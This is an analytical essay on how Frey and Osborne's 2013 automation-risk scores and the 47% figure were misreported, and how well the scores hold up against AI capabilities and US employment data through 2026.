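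In Britain, *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* (Chu, 2015) dropped Haldane's "up to" but kept "at risk" and "in the coming decades". A year later Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, mentioned the estimate in a speech, and the Daily Mail's headline was "Bank Chief: Robots to steal 15M of your jobs". Full Fact's *Robots and the future of your job* (2016) corrected the headline by quoting the 2013 paper's caveats about timing, costs, regulation and resistance. It explained the estimate in terms of high-, medium- and low-risk jobs, but didn't mention that the 15 million came from all three groups.

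In 2015 the BBC published an online tool, "Will a robot take your job?", that gave users a percentage for their occupation. The Oxford Martin School reports two million views in the first week, so many people probably saw the scores as answers about their own jobs. Haldane tried the tool while preparing his speech and got 95% for accountants, which he called "the probability of vocational extinction", 33% for hairdressers and 15% for economists.

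The hairdressers' result shows how little an individual can learn from such a number. The American scores were 0.11 for hairdressers and 0.80 for barbers. British statistics put the two in a single occupation, so the British figure of 33% is probably a blend of the two scores. A hairdresser in Leeds would then have scored three times as high as one in Ohio only because British statisticians group jobs differently.

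### Four misreadings

The phrases "Robots to steal" and "troubling prediction" both present an estimate of what machines could do as a forecast of what employers will do. Even if every score were correct, employers might automate very few of the jobs in question, or take fifty years to do so, because the scores leave out costs and the law.

Later accounts of the 2013 paper made its time frame more definite. The paper gives the time in which occupations might become automatable as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The Executive Office of the President removed the "perhaps". TechRadar's *Almost half of all US jobs could be taken over* (2016) put the 47% at risk "in the next two decades", as did a news item about the White House report from the Oxford Martin School (2016), Frey's own institution. Even Lippolis, a careful critic of the method, describes it as estimating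 feasibility over the next one or two decades. The time frame matters for policy because, as the Council of Economic Advisers pointed out, the economy might need decades to recover if half of all jobs became obsolete next year, but the same change spread over many decades would be much less likely to cause mass unemployment.

The 47% is a share of employment, not any particular worker's risk. Registered nurses score 0.009 and cashiers 0.97, so 47% describes neither well. The 0.97 applies to cashiers' work in general, so it isn't an individual cashier's chance of losing her job. That also depends on whether and when her employer buys the machines, and whether she has retired or changed jobs by then.

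Jobs at risk also differ from net job losses. Frey and Osborne left out the jobs that cheaper goods and new industries might create, and history suggests there can be many. According to Haldane, British output per unit of labour has grown by about 1.1% a year since 1750, yet about half the population has a job, much as in the early nineteenth century. The World Bank gives the example of cash machines, which spread while the number of bank branches and bank employees grew. New jobs may not always make up for lost ones, but anyone who subtracts 47% from total employment assumes that no new jobs will be created.

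### How far the paper invited them

Frey and Osborne warned in the limitations section of their 2013 paper that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they repeated the point in the conclusion. They also called predictions about technology "notoriously difficult", citing Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

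But the paper also contains plenty of forecasts. The introduction includes the claim that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". According to the discussion of the results, high-scoring occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and the probability scale can serve as "a rough timeline". The phrase "our model predicts" appears at least four times, once about which workers computers will mainly replace "in the near future". The conclusion defines jobs at risk as "jobs we expect could be automated relatively soon". The abstract gives the 47% "at risk" figure but leaves out both technical feasibility and the warning.

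Frey and Osborne contradicted themselves about timing. In the section on limitations, they wrote that they avoided predicting how many years it would take to overcome the engineering bottlenecks. But earlier in the paper they had predicted that occupations involving those bottlenecks were unlikely to be automated "over the next decade or two".

In April 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They described it as an estimate of how exposed existing jobs were to recent technology and added that it "said nothing about the pace at which jobs will be automated away". This is a fair account of the calculation, which contains no dates, prices or rates of adoption, but not of the paper, because its phrases "relatively soon" and "a rough timeline" both refer to pace. They also wrote that they had given no timeline in 2013, and they quoted the passage with the warning at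 length but left out the sentence about the timeline.

The same article treats the study as a prediction when that favours the study. In it, Osborne and Frey cited the opening of the restaurant Eatsa as proof that the algorithm was right about waiters. If a restaurant that opened after the study can count in its favour, later events that contradict the study should count too.

Osborne and Frey have a stronger case when they object to readers who saw "an employment apocalypse" in the figure. Their 2013 paper opens with the economist John Maynard Keynes's warning about technological unemployment, but it concludes that low-skilled workers will move to tasks that machines can't do, and it does not predict mass unemployment. Osborne and Frey suggested that a similar estimate made in 1900 would probably have produced a similar figure, given how many people then worked on farms.

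So readers had little excuse for taking the 47% as a net job loss or as a personal risk. But Frey and Osborne are partly responsible for readers treating it as a forecast with a deadline. A journalist who wrote in 2013 that computers would soon replace most office clerks and truck drivers would have reported the paper's prediction accurately, even though its method could not support that prediction.

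### The figure in 2026

By October 2026 the study had more than 22,500 citations on Google Scholar, according to the Oxford Martin School. These include citations by critics such as Coelli and Borland, so the count measures attention rather than agreement. Lippolis argues that such estimates spread partly because they give a simple, precise number for a risk that is otherwise hard to describe, and that people often cite them "in rather uncritical fashion".

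In January 2015 the School also set up what is now its Programme on the Future of Work, which grew out of the 2013 paper and builds on it. With the bank Citi, the programme produced seven editions of a report called *Technology at Work* between 2015 and 2023. Its directors have given oral evidence to several parliamentary inquiries, from a Commons inquiry into robotics and AI in 2016 to the Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce in 2026. Members of Parliament still wanted the directors' advice in 2026, but that doesn't mean they endorsed the 47% figure.

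In November 2026 the Oxford Martin School, where the scores originated, published an account of the programme's impact that reports the 47% accurately. It refers to employment "in occupations at high risk of computerisation" and explains that the estimate concerned technological capabilities and did not predict how many jobs would disappear or when. This is a clear improvement on the School's 2016 news item. But the same page credits the White House with finding that 83% of US jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation. The 83% is the median score for those jobs, and ten years on it is still being misreported as a share of jobs.

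A short headline can avoid all four misreadings: "Nearly half of US jobs are in occupations that machines might one day be able to do, study estimates". With more room, an accurate sentence would be:

> In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were in occupations with at least a 70% chance of being fully automatable at some unspecified time. They used a model trained on a small group's judgements of 70 occupations. They did not estimate how many of those jobs employers would automate.

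## Checking the scores against events since 2013

Researchers can compare the 2013 scores with what machines do now, which tests feasibility, the thing Frey and Osborne set out to estimate. It is easier to compare the scores with changes in employment, because governments count jobs every year, but employment also depends on prices, demand, law and many other factors.

The two comparisons can give very different answers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was much closer to the truth about the technology than about the jobs. Ten years later, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance. But radiologists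 are in higher demand than before, and some hospitals have backlogs of over a month.

### Creative and social work

In 2013 writers and authors scored 0.038, applications software developers 0.042, mathematicians 0.047 and graphic designers 0.082. Frey and Osborne thought such work was safe because it needs creative intelligence. As of late 2026, AI systems write fluent prose, make illustrations from a short description and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

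The AI company Anthropic estimates that language models could in theory perform 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative occupations. Actual use is far lower. Its own model, Claude, covers 33% of the computer and mathematical tasks, judging by records of how people use it at work.

The creative bottleneck is therefore much weaker than it was in 2013. The low scores could still be right, though, because the 2013 test requires machines to do every task in an occupation. Even if an AI system writes the code, a developer may still have to find out what the customer needs and decide whether the result is good enough to release.

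Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do. They changed their minds most about social intelligence. They now thought that, as a general rule, AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely. They expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear, and noted that Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. They still considered work that depends on meeting people safe, because personal contact builds trust and language models have no bodies.

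This revision replaces one bottleneck with another. The 2013 variables measured how much persuasion or negotiation a job needs, but not whether the worker does it face to face. A telephone negotiator and a hostage negotiator could have the same O*NET rating for negotiation but very different prospects under the 2023 rule.

They conceded less on creativity. They thought generative AI was good at recombining existing ideas but poor at conceptual leaps, so it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. Their main argument was that AI does best when people can specify what to optimise, such as the score in a video game, which they can't do for something entirely new. They asked what prompt Marcel Duchamp could have given a machine to get *Fountain*, the urinal he exhibited as art.

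The results in mathematics only partly count against this argument. A computer can check a proof, so mathematics, unlike conceptual art, has something like a score to optimise. But a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years is hard to dismiss as a variation on existing work. If AI can be original wherever somebody can check the answer, the bottleneck applies to much less of science and engineering than Frey and Osborne assumed.

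Frey and Osborne's forecast of AI's limits has held up less well. In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, they wrote that the upper bound for current language models "may not be too far from current models". Their reasons included a shortage of new training text, the cost of training and the persistence of made-up answers. Models have improved a great deal since then. Frey and Osborne had made the forecast conditional on there being no major breakthroughs, but they didn't define a breakthrough, so anyone can count later progress as one and the forecast can't be proved false.

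In 2013, Frey and Osborne observed that to make a subtle joke, a computer in principle needed only a large database of human jokes and a way to benchmark its performance. They returned to this observation in 2023 and wrote, "We now have both." So the 2013 paper already contained a reason to doubt that taste and humour would resist learning from examples, which weakens its original case.

### Physical work

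Many manual occupations had high scores in 2013, including heavy truck drivers (0.79) and restaurant cooks (0.96). The best current measure of what robots can do is the index in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). The index covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 US occupations, weighted by working time and employment, according to a Korean news report (Choi, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*).

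| Quantity | Share |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks, as a share of all working time | 46% |
| Physical tasks that robots can do in at least some settings | 74% |
| Those tasks, as a share of all working time | 34% |
| Job tasks for which robots are cost-competitive with people | 0.3% |

Robots can do some of these tasks only in places designed for them, such as an assembly line. They can do others in fairly orderly places, such as a warehouse, and a few in unpredictable ones, such as a public road. This dependence on setting fits well with Frey and Osborne's description of the perception and manipulation bottleneck, which was about clutter and irregularity, though their O*NET measures captured it poorly.

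The score for truck drivers looks reasonable, because driverless taxis already carry passengers and Anthropic rates driving jobs as highly exposed to existing robots. The score for restaurant cooks is harder to defend. If robots can do most physical work only in limited settings, a 96% chance that they could do everything a cook does in an ordinary kitchen was too high for the equipment of 2013 and still looks too high now. Nurses scored 0.009, and today's robots can do little of their work even in highly controlled environments. The same is true of general repair work, which mostly had middling scores.

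The index counts tasks one at a time, so it can't show how many occupations robots could take over completely. For example, a robot with a camera can weld, but Choi reports that automating the surrounding work as well, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

Frey and Osborne would object that employers could automate welding without copying the welder's job as it is. In their 2023 article, they pointed out that electric street lights replaced lamplighters, and no one had to build a robot that could carry a ladder. Each of the first electric lights had a switch that even a child could use, and later a substation controlled them all. Frey and Osborne concluded that counting the share of tasks a machine can do gives misleading results. This is a fair warning about the robot index, but it also applies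 to the 2013 scores, because the O*NET measures described jobs as people did them at the time.

For robots, cost is a bigger obstacle than ability. Their prices have fallen by about 3% a year. At that rate, Anthropic expects the share of tasks where robots are cost-competitive to reach 10% in 40 years, when prices would be about 30% of today's level. A 20% price cut, which would take about seven years, would raise the share only to 0.8%. Frey and Osborne left prices out because they thought labour would eventually become expensive enough to make automation profitable. For physical work, that could take several decades.

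These projections could easily be wrong, since a new design or cheaper mass production could break the price trend. But past forecasts have usually expected robots too soon. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collected examples in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, including a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away and a South Korean minister who expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

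AI models are now speeding up part of robotics. In August 2025, Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts tried to make a four-legged robot perform a series of tasks. The company's best model at the time could not do this alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a newer model, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the teams had completed. It also says that language models are far from having solved robotics. Writing a robot's software is closer to programming than to handling objects, so the result is stronger evidence about software developers than about warehouse workers.

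Perception remains a weakness even for strong models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as text and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the text versions but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulations. One brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the results show that skill with language doesn't automatically carry over to physical work.

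Frey and Osborne predicted that the perception and manipulation bottleneck would be overcome before the creative and social ones. So far, the largest advances have been in creative and social tasks done on a screen. Anthropic estimates that robots typically become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical tasks each year. If that rate applied from 2013 to 2026, robots could already do about two thirds of physical tasks in 2013, compared with three quarters now, by the same generous standard. The mistaken order is a clearer failure than anything in the individual scores, because a predicted order can be wrong even if it has no dates.

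### The 2013 scores beside newer measures

Newer measures of exposure to language models often reverse the 2013 ranking. Slides published in 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compare the 2013 scores with "AI applicability scores", which Tomlinson and colleagues constructed in 2025 from people's conversations with Microsoft Copilot. Across the 73 matched occupations, average applicability is 17% in the 2013 high-risk group, 21% in the middle group and 28% in the low-risk group.

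The slides list writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service as now highly susceptible to automation and add that Frey and Osborne classified many of these as relatively safe. That is true of writers and software developers but not of much of sales, where telemarketers scored 0.99 and retail salespersons 0.92. A high applicability value also doesn't mean that a job is automatable, because applicability measures how well AI's uses match an occupation's work, regardless of whether the AI helps or replaces the worker.

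Anthropic's measure, which uses records of what people do with Claude, shows a similar reversal. According to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), computer programmers are the most exposed, with 75% of their tasks covered, and cooks and dishwashers are among the least exposed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne's model gave programmers 0.48 and restaurant cooks 0.96, and the labellers gave dishwashers a 1.

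A low value for cooks on this measure doesn't contradict their high 2013 score, because Frey and Osborne included robots and the newer measures mostly don't. A fairer comparison includes both robots and language models. Anthropic finds that about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to one or the other. The remaining fifth is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Those are two of the three bottlenecks to automation that Frey and Osborne identified in 2013. The third, creative intelligence, is missing from this list.

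The newer measures also differ from one another. The investment firm Apollo (2026) charted several exposure studies together, and their estimates differ most for the occupations with the highest average exposure. So the result of testing the 2013 scores against a single newer measure would depend partly on which measure was chosen.

The US government now publishes its own ranking, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which has four levels from low to very high. According to the news site TechInformed, the Bureau combined five outside measures. Three compare AI's abilities with the content of jobs, and two use records of activity on Claude and Copilot. The levels are relative, so nobody can add them up into a new version of the 47% figure. This seems a wise choice, because raters agree much more on rankings than on absolute levels.

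The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps exposure separate from its employment projections. According to *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), those projections still show growing demand for cooks, electricians and home care aides through 2035. They are forecasts, not results, and the Bureau considers the effect of new technology ten years ahead "impossible to predict with precision".

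### Employment from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland tested whether the scores helped to explain which occupations grew and which shrank. They calculated each occupation's percentage change in employment between 2013 and 2018 and fitted regressions of this form:

Change in employment = a + b × score + c × other measures + error

Coelli and Borland recognised that Frey and Osborne had not tried to forecast employment, so they tested only whether the scores helped explain changes in employment, not whether 47% of jobs had gone. If the scores capture a real effect of technology, occupations with higher scores should have had lower employment growth. Coelli and Borland weighted each occupation by its 2013 employment. Their main sample has 701 of the 702 occupations, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no employment figure for hunters and trappers.

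| Other measures in the regression | b, in percentage points | Standard error | Variation explained by the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.6 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| Routine and nonroutine categories | −2.7 | 2.9 | 8.4% |
| Index of routine task intensity | −1.6 | 4.2 | 5.4% |
| Need for perception and manipulation | −7.7 | 2.1 | 5.8% |

The scores alone have some predictive value, but they explain very little of the variation in growth. An occupation with a score of 0 would be expected to grow by 13% over the five years, and one with a score of 1 by about 6%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). The cut-off at 0.7 predicted growth less well. High-risk occupations grew by 7.4% and the others by 10.9%, a gap that would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

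The effect shrinks to −2.7 when the regression also includes the older categories of work (routine or nonroutine, cognitive or manual). It is then statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the categories remain jointly significant (p = 0.003). The categories alone explain 8.2% of the variation, nearly as much as the categories and scores together. Coelli and Borland conclude that the scores add nothing useful to the older approach.

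That conclusion is a little too strong. The standard error is 2.9, so the true value of b could plausibly lie between about −8 and +3, a range that includes the original −6.6. The scores and the categories also overlap heavily, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In 2013, 81% of employment in routine cognitive occupations was at high risk, compared with 12% in nonroutine cognitive ones.

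The older theory didn't do especially well either. Its categories' advantage comes entirely from routine cognitive work, which in this study means office and sales jobs. Employment in those jobs grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%. Those three include routine manual jobs such as factory work, which should have done poorly too if machines were replacing routine work in general. The regressions show that office and sales jobs grew slowly, which both theories had predicted.

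Coelli and Borland also tried a more detailed measure, an index of how routine each occupation's work is. The index covers only 666 occupations because it relies on pre-O*NET job descriptions. Used alone, it predicts slower growth in routine work (p = 0.023), and when the regression includes both, the scores contribute almost nothing (p = 0.704). But the index is weaker over the longer period from 2010 to 2018, with an effect only about one and a half times its standard error. The scores' own effect over that period is −7.1 with a standard error of 3.9, and it turns slightly positive once the regression includes the categories.

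Coelli and Borland also tested manual skill, which the labellers hadn't treated as an obstacle to automation. They combined the three perception and manipulation measures and sorted occupations into thirds with about equal employment. Occupations in the lowest third grew by 6.3 points less than those in the middle third, as the bottleneck theory implies. But those in the highest third also grew slightly less than the middle third, which the theory doesn't explain. Allowing for manual skill strengthened the estimated effect of the scores from −6.6 to −7.7 and made the estimate more precise. So the scores might have predicted employment better if the labels had followed Frey and Osborne's theory more closely. Even then, the effect shrinks to −2.6 when the regression includes the routine index.

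The scores were a poor guide to employment in some large occupations. Personal care aides were rated at high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. The job wasn't disappearing, though its growth can't show whether a machine could have done it, because an ageing population needs more care whatever machines can do.

### Employment from 2019 to 2024

The Chicago Fed slides give a more recent comparison for the same 73 occupations. The last column below shows the averages recalculated without three occupations whose figures look unreliable, assuming that the published averages weight every occupation equally.

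| Risk group in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment | Without doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −2.6% | −6.4% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6.3% | −6.3% |
| Low | 19 | +1.9% | +9.2% |

In the high-risk group, the doubtful figures are for models, whose employment supposedly rose by 131% and annual wages by 124%. Modelling is a small occupation, and such a jump in pay suggests the survey counted a different mix of people. In the low-risk group, employment under "Surgical Assistants/Physician Assistants" fell by 79%, probably because the figures for the two years cover different occupations. Employment of database administrators and architects fell by 42%, very likely because the later figure covers only one of the two jobs. Without these three entries, the gap between the high and low groups grows from under 5 points to almost 16.

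This supports the slides' conclusion that the earlier risk scores are reflected in average employment, at least for the comparison between high and low risk. Employment in the moderate group fell about as much as in the high group, so the scores didn't separate those two. The sample isn't representative either. Every occupation the slides list individually has an AI applicability of at most 3% or at least 34%, so the 73 occupations seem to come from the two ends of that scale. Simple averages also give dredge operators as much weight as telemarketers, regardless of how many people do each job, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period.

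Individual occupations varied widely:

| Occupation | 2013 score | Hand label | AI applicability | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | none | 40% | −51% |
| Models | 0.98 | none | 35% | +131% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | 1 | 35% | −48% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | 1 | 1% | +28% |
| Market research analysts | 0.61 | 1 | 35% | +27% |
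| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | none | 35% | +29% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | none | 35% | +26% |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | none | 39% | −16% |

All of these were among the five largest gains or losses in their risk group, so a typical occupation changed less. They are still useful for checking particular claims. Telemarketers had the highest score in the 2013 list, and their number halved in five years. But Blinder had ranked them among the most offshorable workers in 2007, so some of the jobs may have moved abroad rather than been automated. Switchboard operators also lost nearly half their jobs, presumably in part because of mobile phones and automatic menus, which needed no machine learning.

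The growth in jobs for industrial truck operators, who include forklift drivers, is harder to reconcile with Frey and Osborne's estimates. The labellers considered all of these workers' tasks automatable, and ten years later Frey and Osborne still listed forklift drivers among the workers whom machines seemed likely to replace. Yet employment rose by 28%. More online shopping means more warehouses, which need more drivers until robots become cheaper.

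As with Eatsa and waiters, Frey and Osborne picked out one success after the event when they wrote about fashion models. Their 2023 article cited the occupation's high score as an early glimpse of generative AI, because companies were by then generating digital models in large numbers. The employment figure for models is too unreliable to refute them, but it doesn't show an occupation in decline.

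Changes in the occupational codes make longer comparisons difficult. Frey and Osborne scored developers of applications and of systems software separately, but the 2018 revision merged them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also now publishes a combined employment figure for personal care aides and home health aides. Anyone extending the 2013 comparison to 2024 has to combine the old categories first, or a change of code will look like a large rise or fall in employment.

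### Young workers in 2026

Recent evidence on AI and jobs is mixed, and much of it concerns young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

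If AI caused the American gap, the 2013 scores were a poor guide to it. Many of the jobs most exposed to language models had low scores, and each score assigns the same risk to every worker in an occupation, regardless of age. Firms may stop recruiting juniors in an occupation long before machines can do all of its tasks.

### What employment can settle

Employment can rise in an occupation even as machines take over its tasks. In *The Australian labour market and the digital economy*, Borland and Coelli (2022) distinguish three effects at a firm that adopts a labour-saving technology. Machines displace people from some tasks, but the technology may also create new tasks for people, and lower costs may let the firm sell more and hire more people. The firm's total employment may therefore rise or fall. Competing firms that don't adopt the technology may lose customers and cut jobs, while firms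 in other markets gain because their customers have more money to spend. Borland and Coelli found no evidence that digital technology had reduced the total amount of work in Australia.

New technology can also hurt workers in occupations that machines can't take over. Frey and Osborne compared generative AI to satellite navigation, which let people with little knowledge of a city compete with experienced taxi drivers. When Uber entered an American city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10%, according to research by Frey and colleagues. Frey and Osborne expected writers and designers to face the same kind of competition from less skilled people using AI. Neither a score for full automation nor a count of jobs measures this effect.

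Employment data are still useful despite these problems. If technology matters for jobs at all, occupations that machines can do should grow more slowly than others on average, even if many exceptions have good explanations. Anthropic found such a pattern over the past 50 years, when jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in employment and wages. Five years may be too short for a test, but a weak relationship over a short period counts against Frey and Osborne's statement that high-scoring occupations would probably disappear "relatively soon".

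A better test of the scores would be to give machines the work of every occupation in 2033, when the two decades that Frey and Osborne loosely mentioned will be over, and see whether they can do all of it. If the scores were sound, machines would be able to do nearly all the occupations scoring 0.9 or more, but only about five of the 168 scoring below 0.1. These low-scoring occupations rely on similar abilities, so one advance in AI could make many of them automatable together. However closely they are linked, though, an expected number of five means there is at most a 10% chance that 50 or more would be automatable. If machines could do all the work of 50 such occupations by then, including writers, designers and mathematicians, the low scores would almost certainly have been too low.
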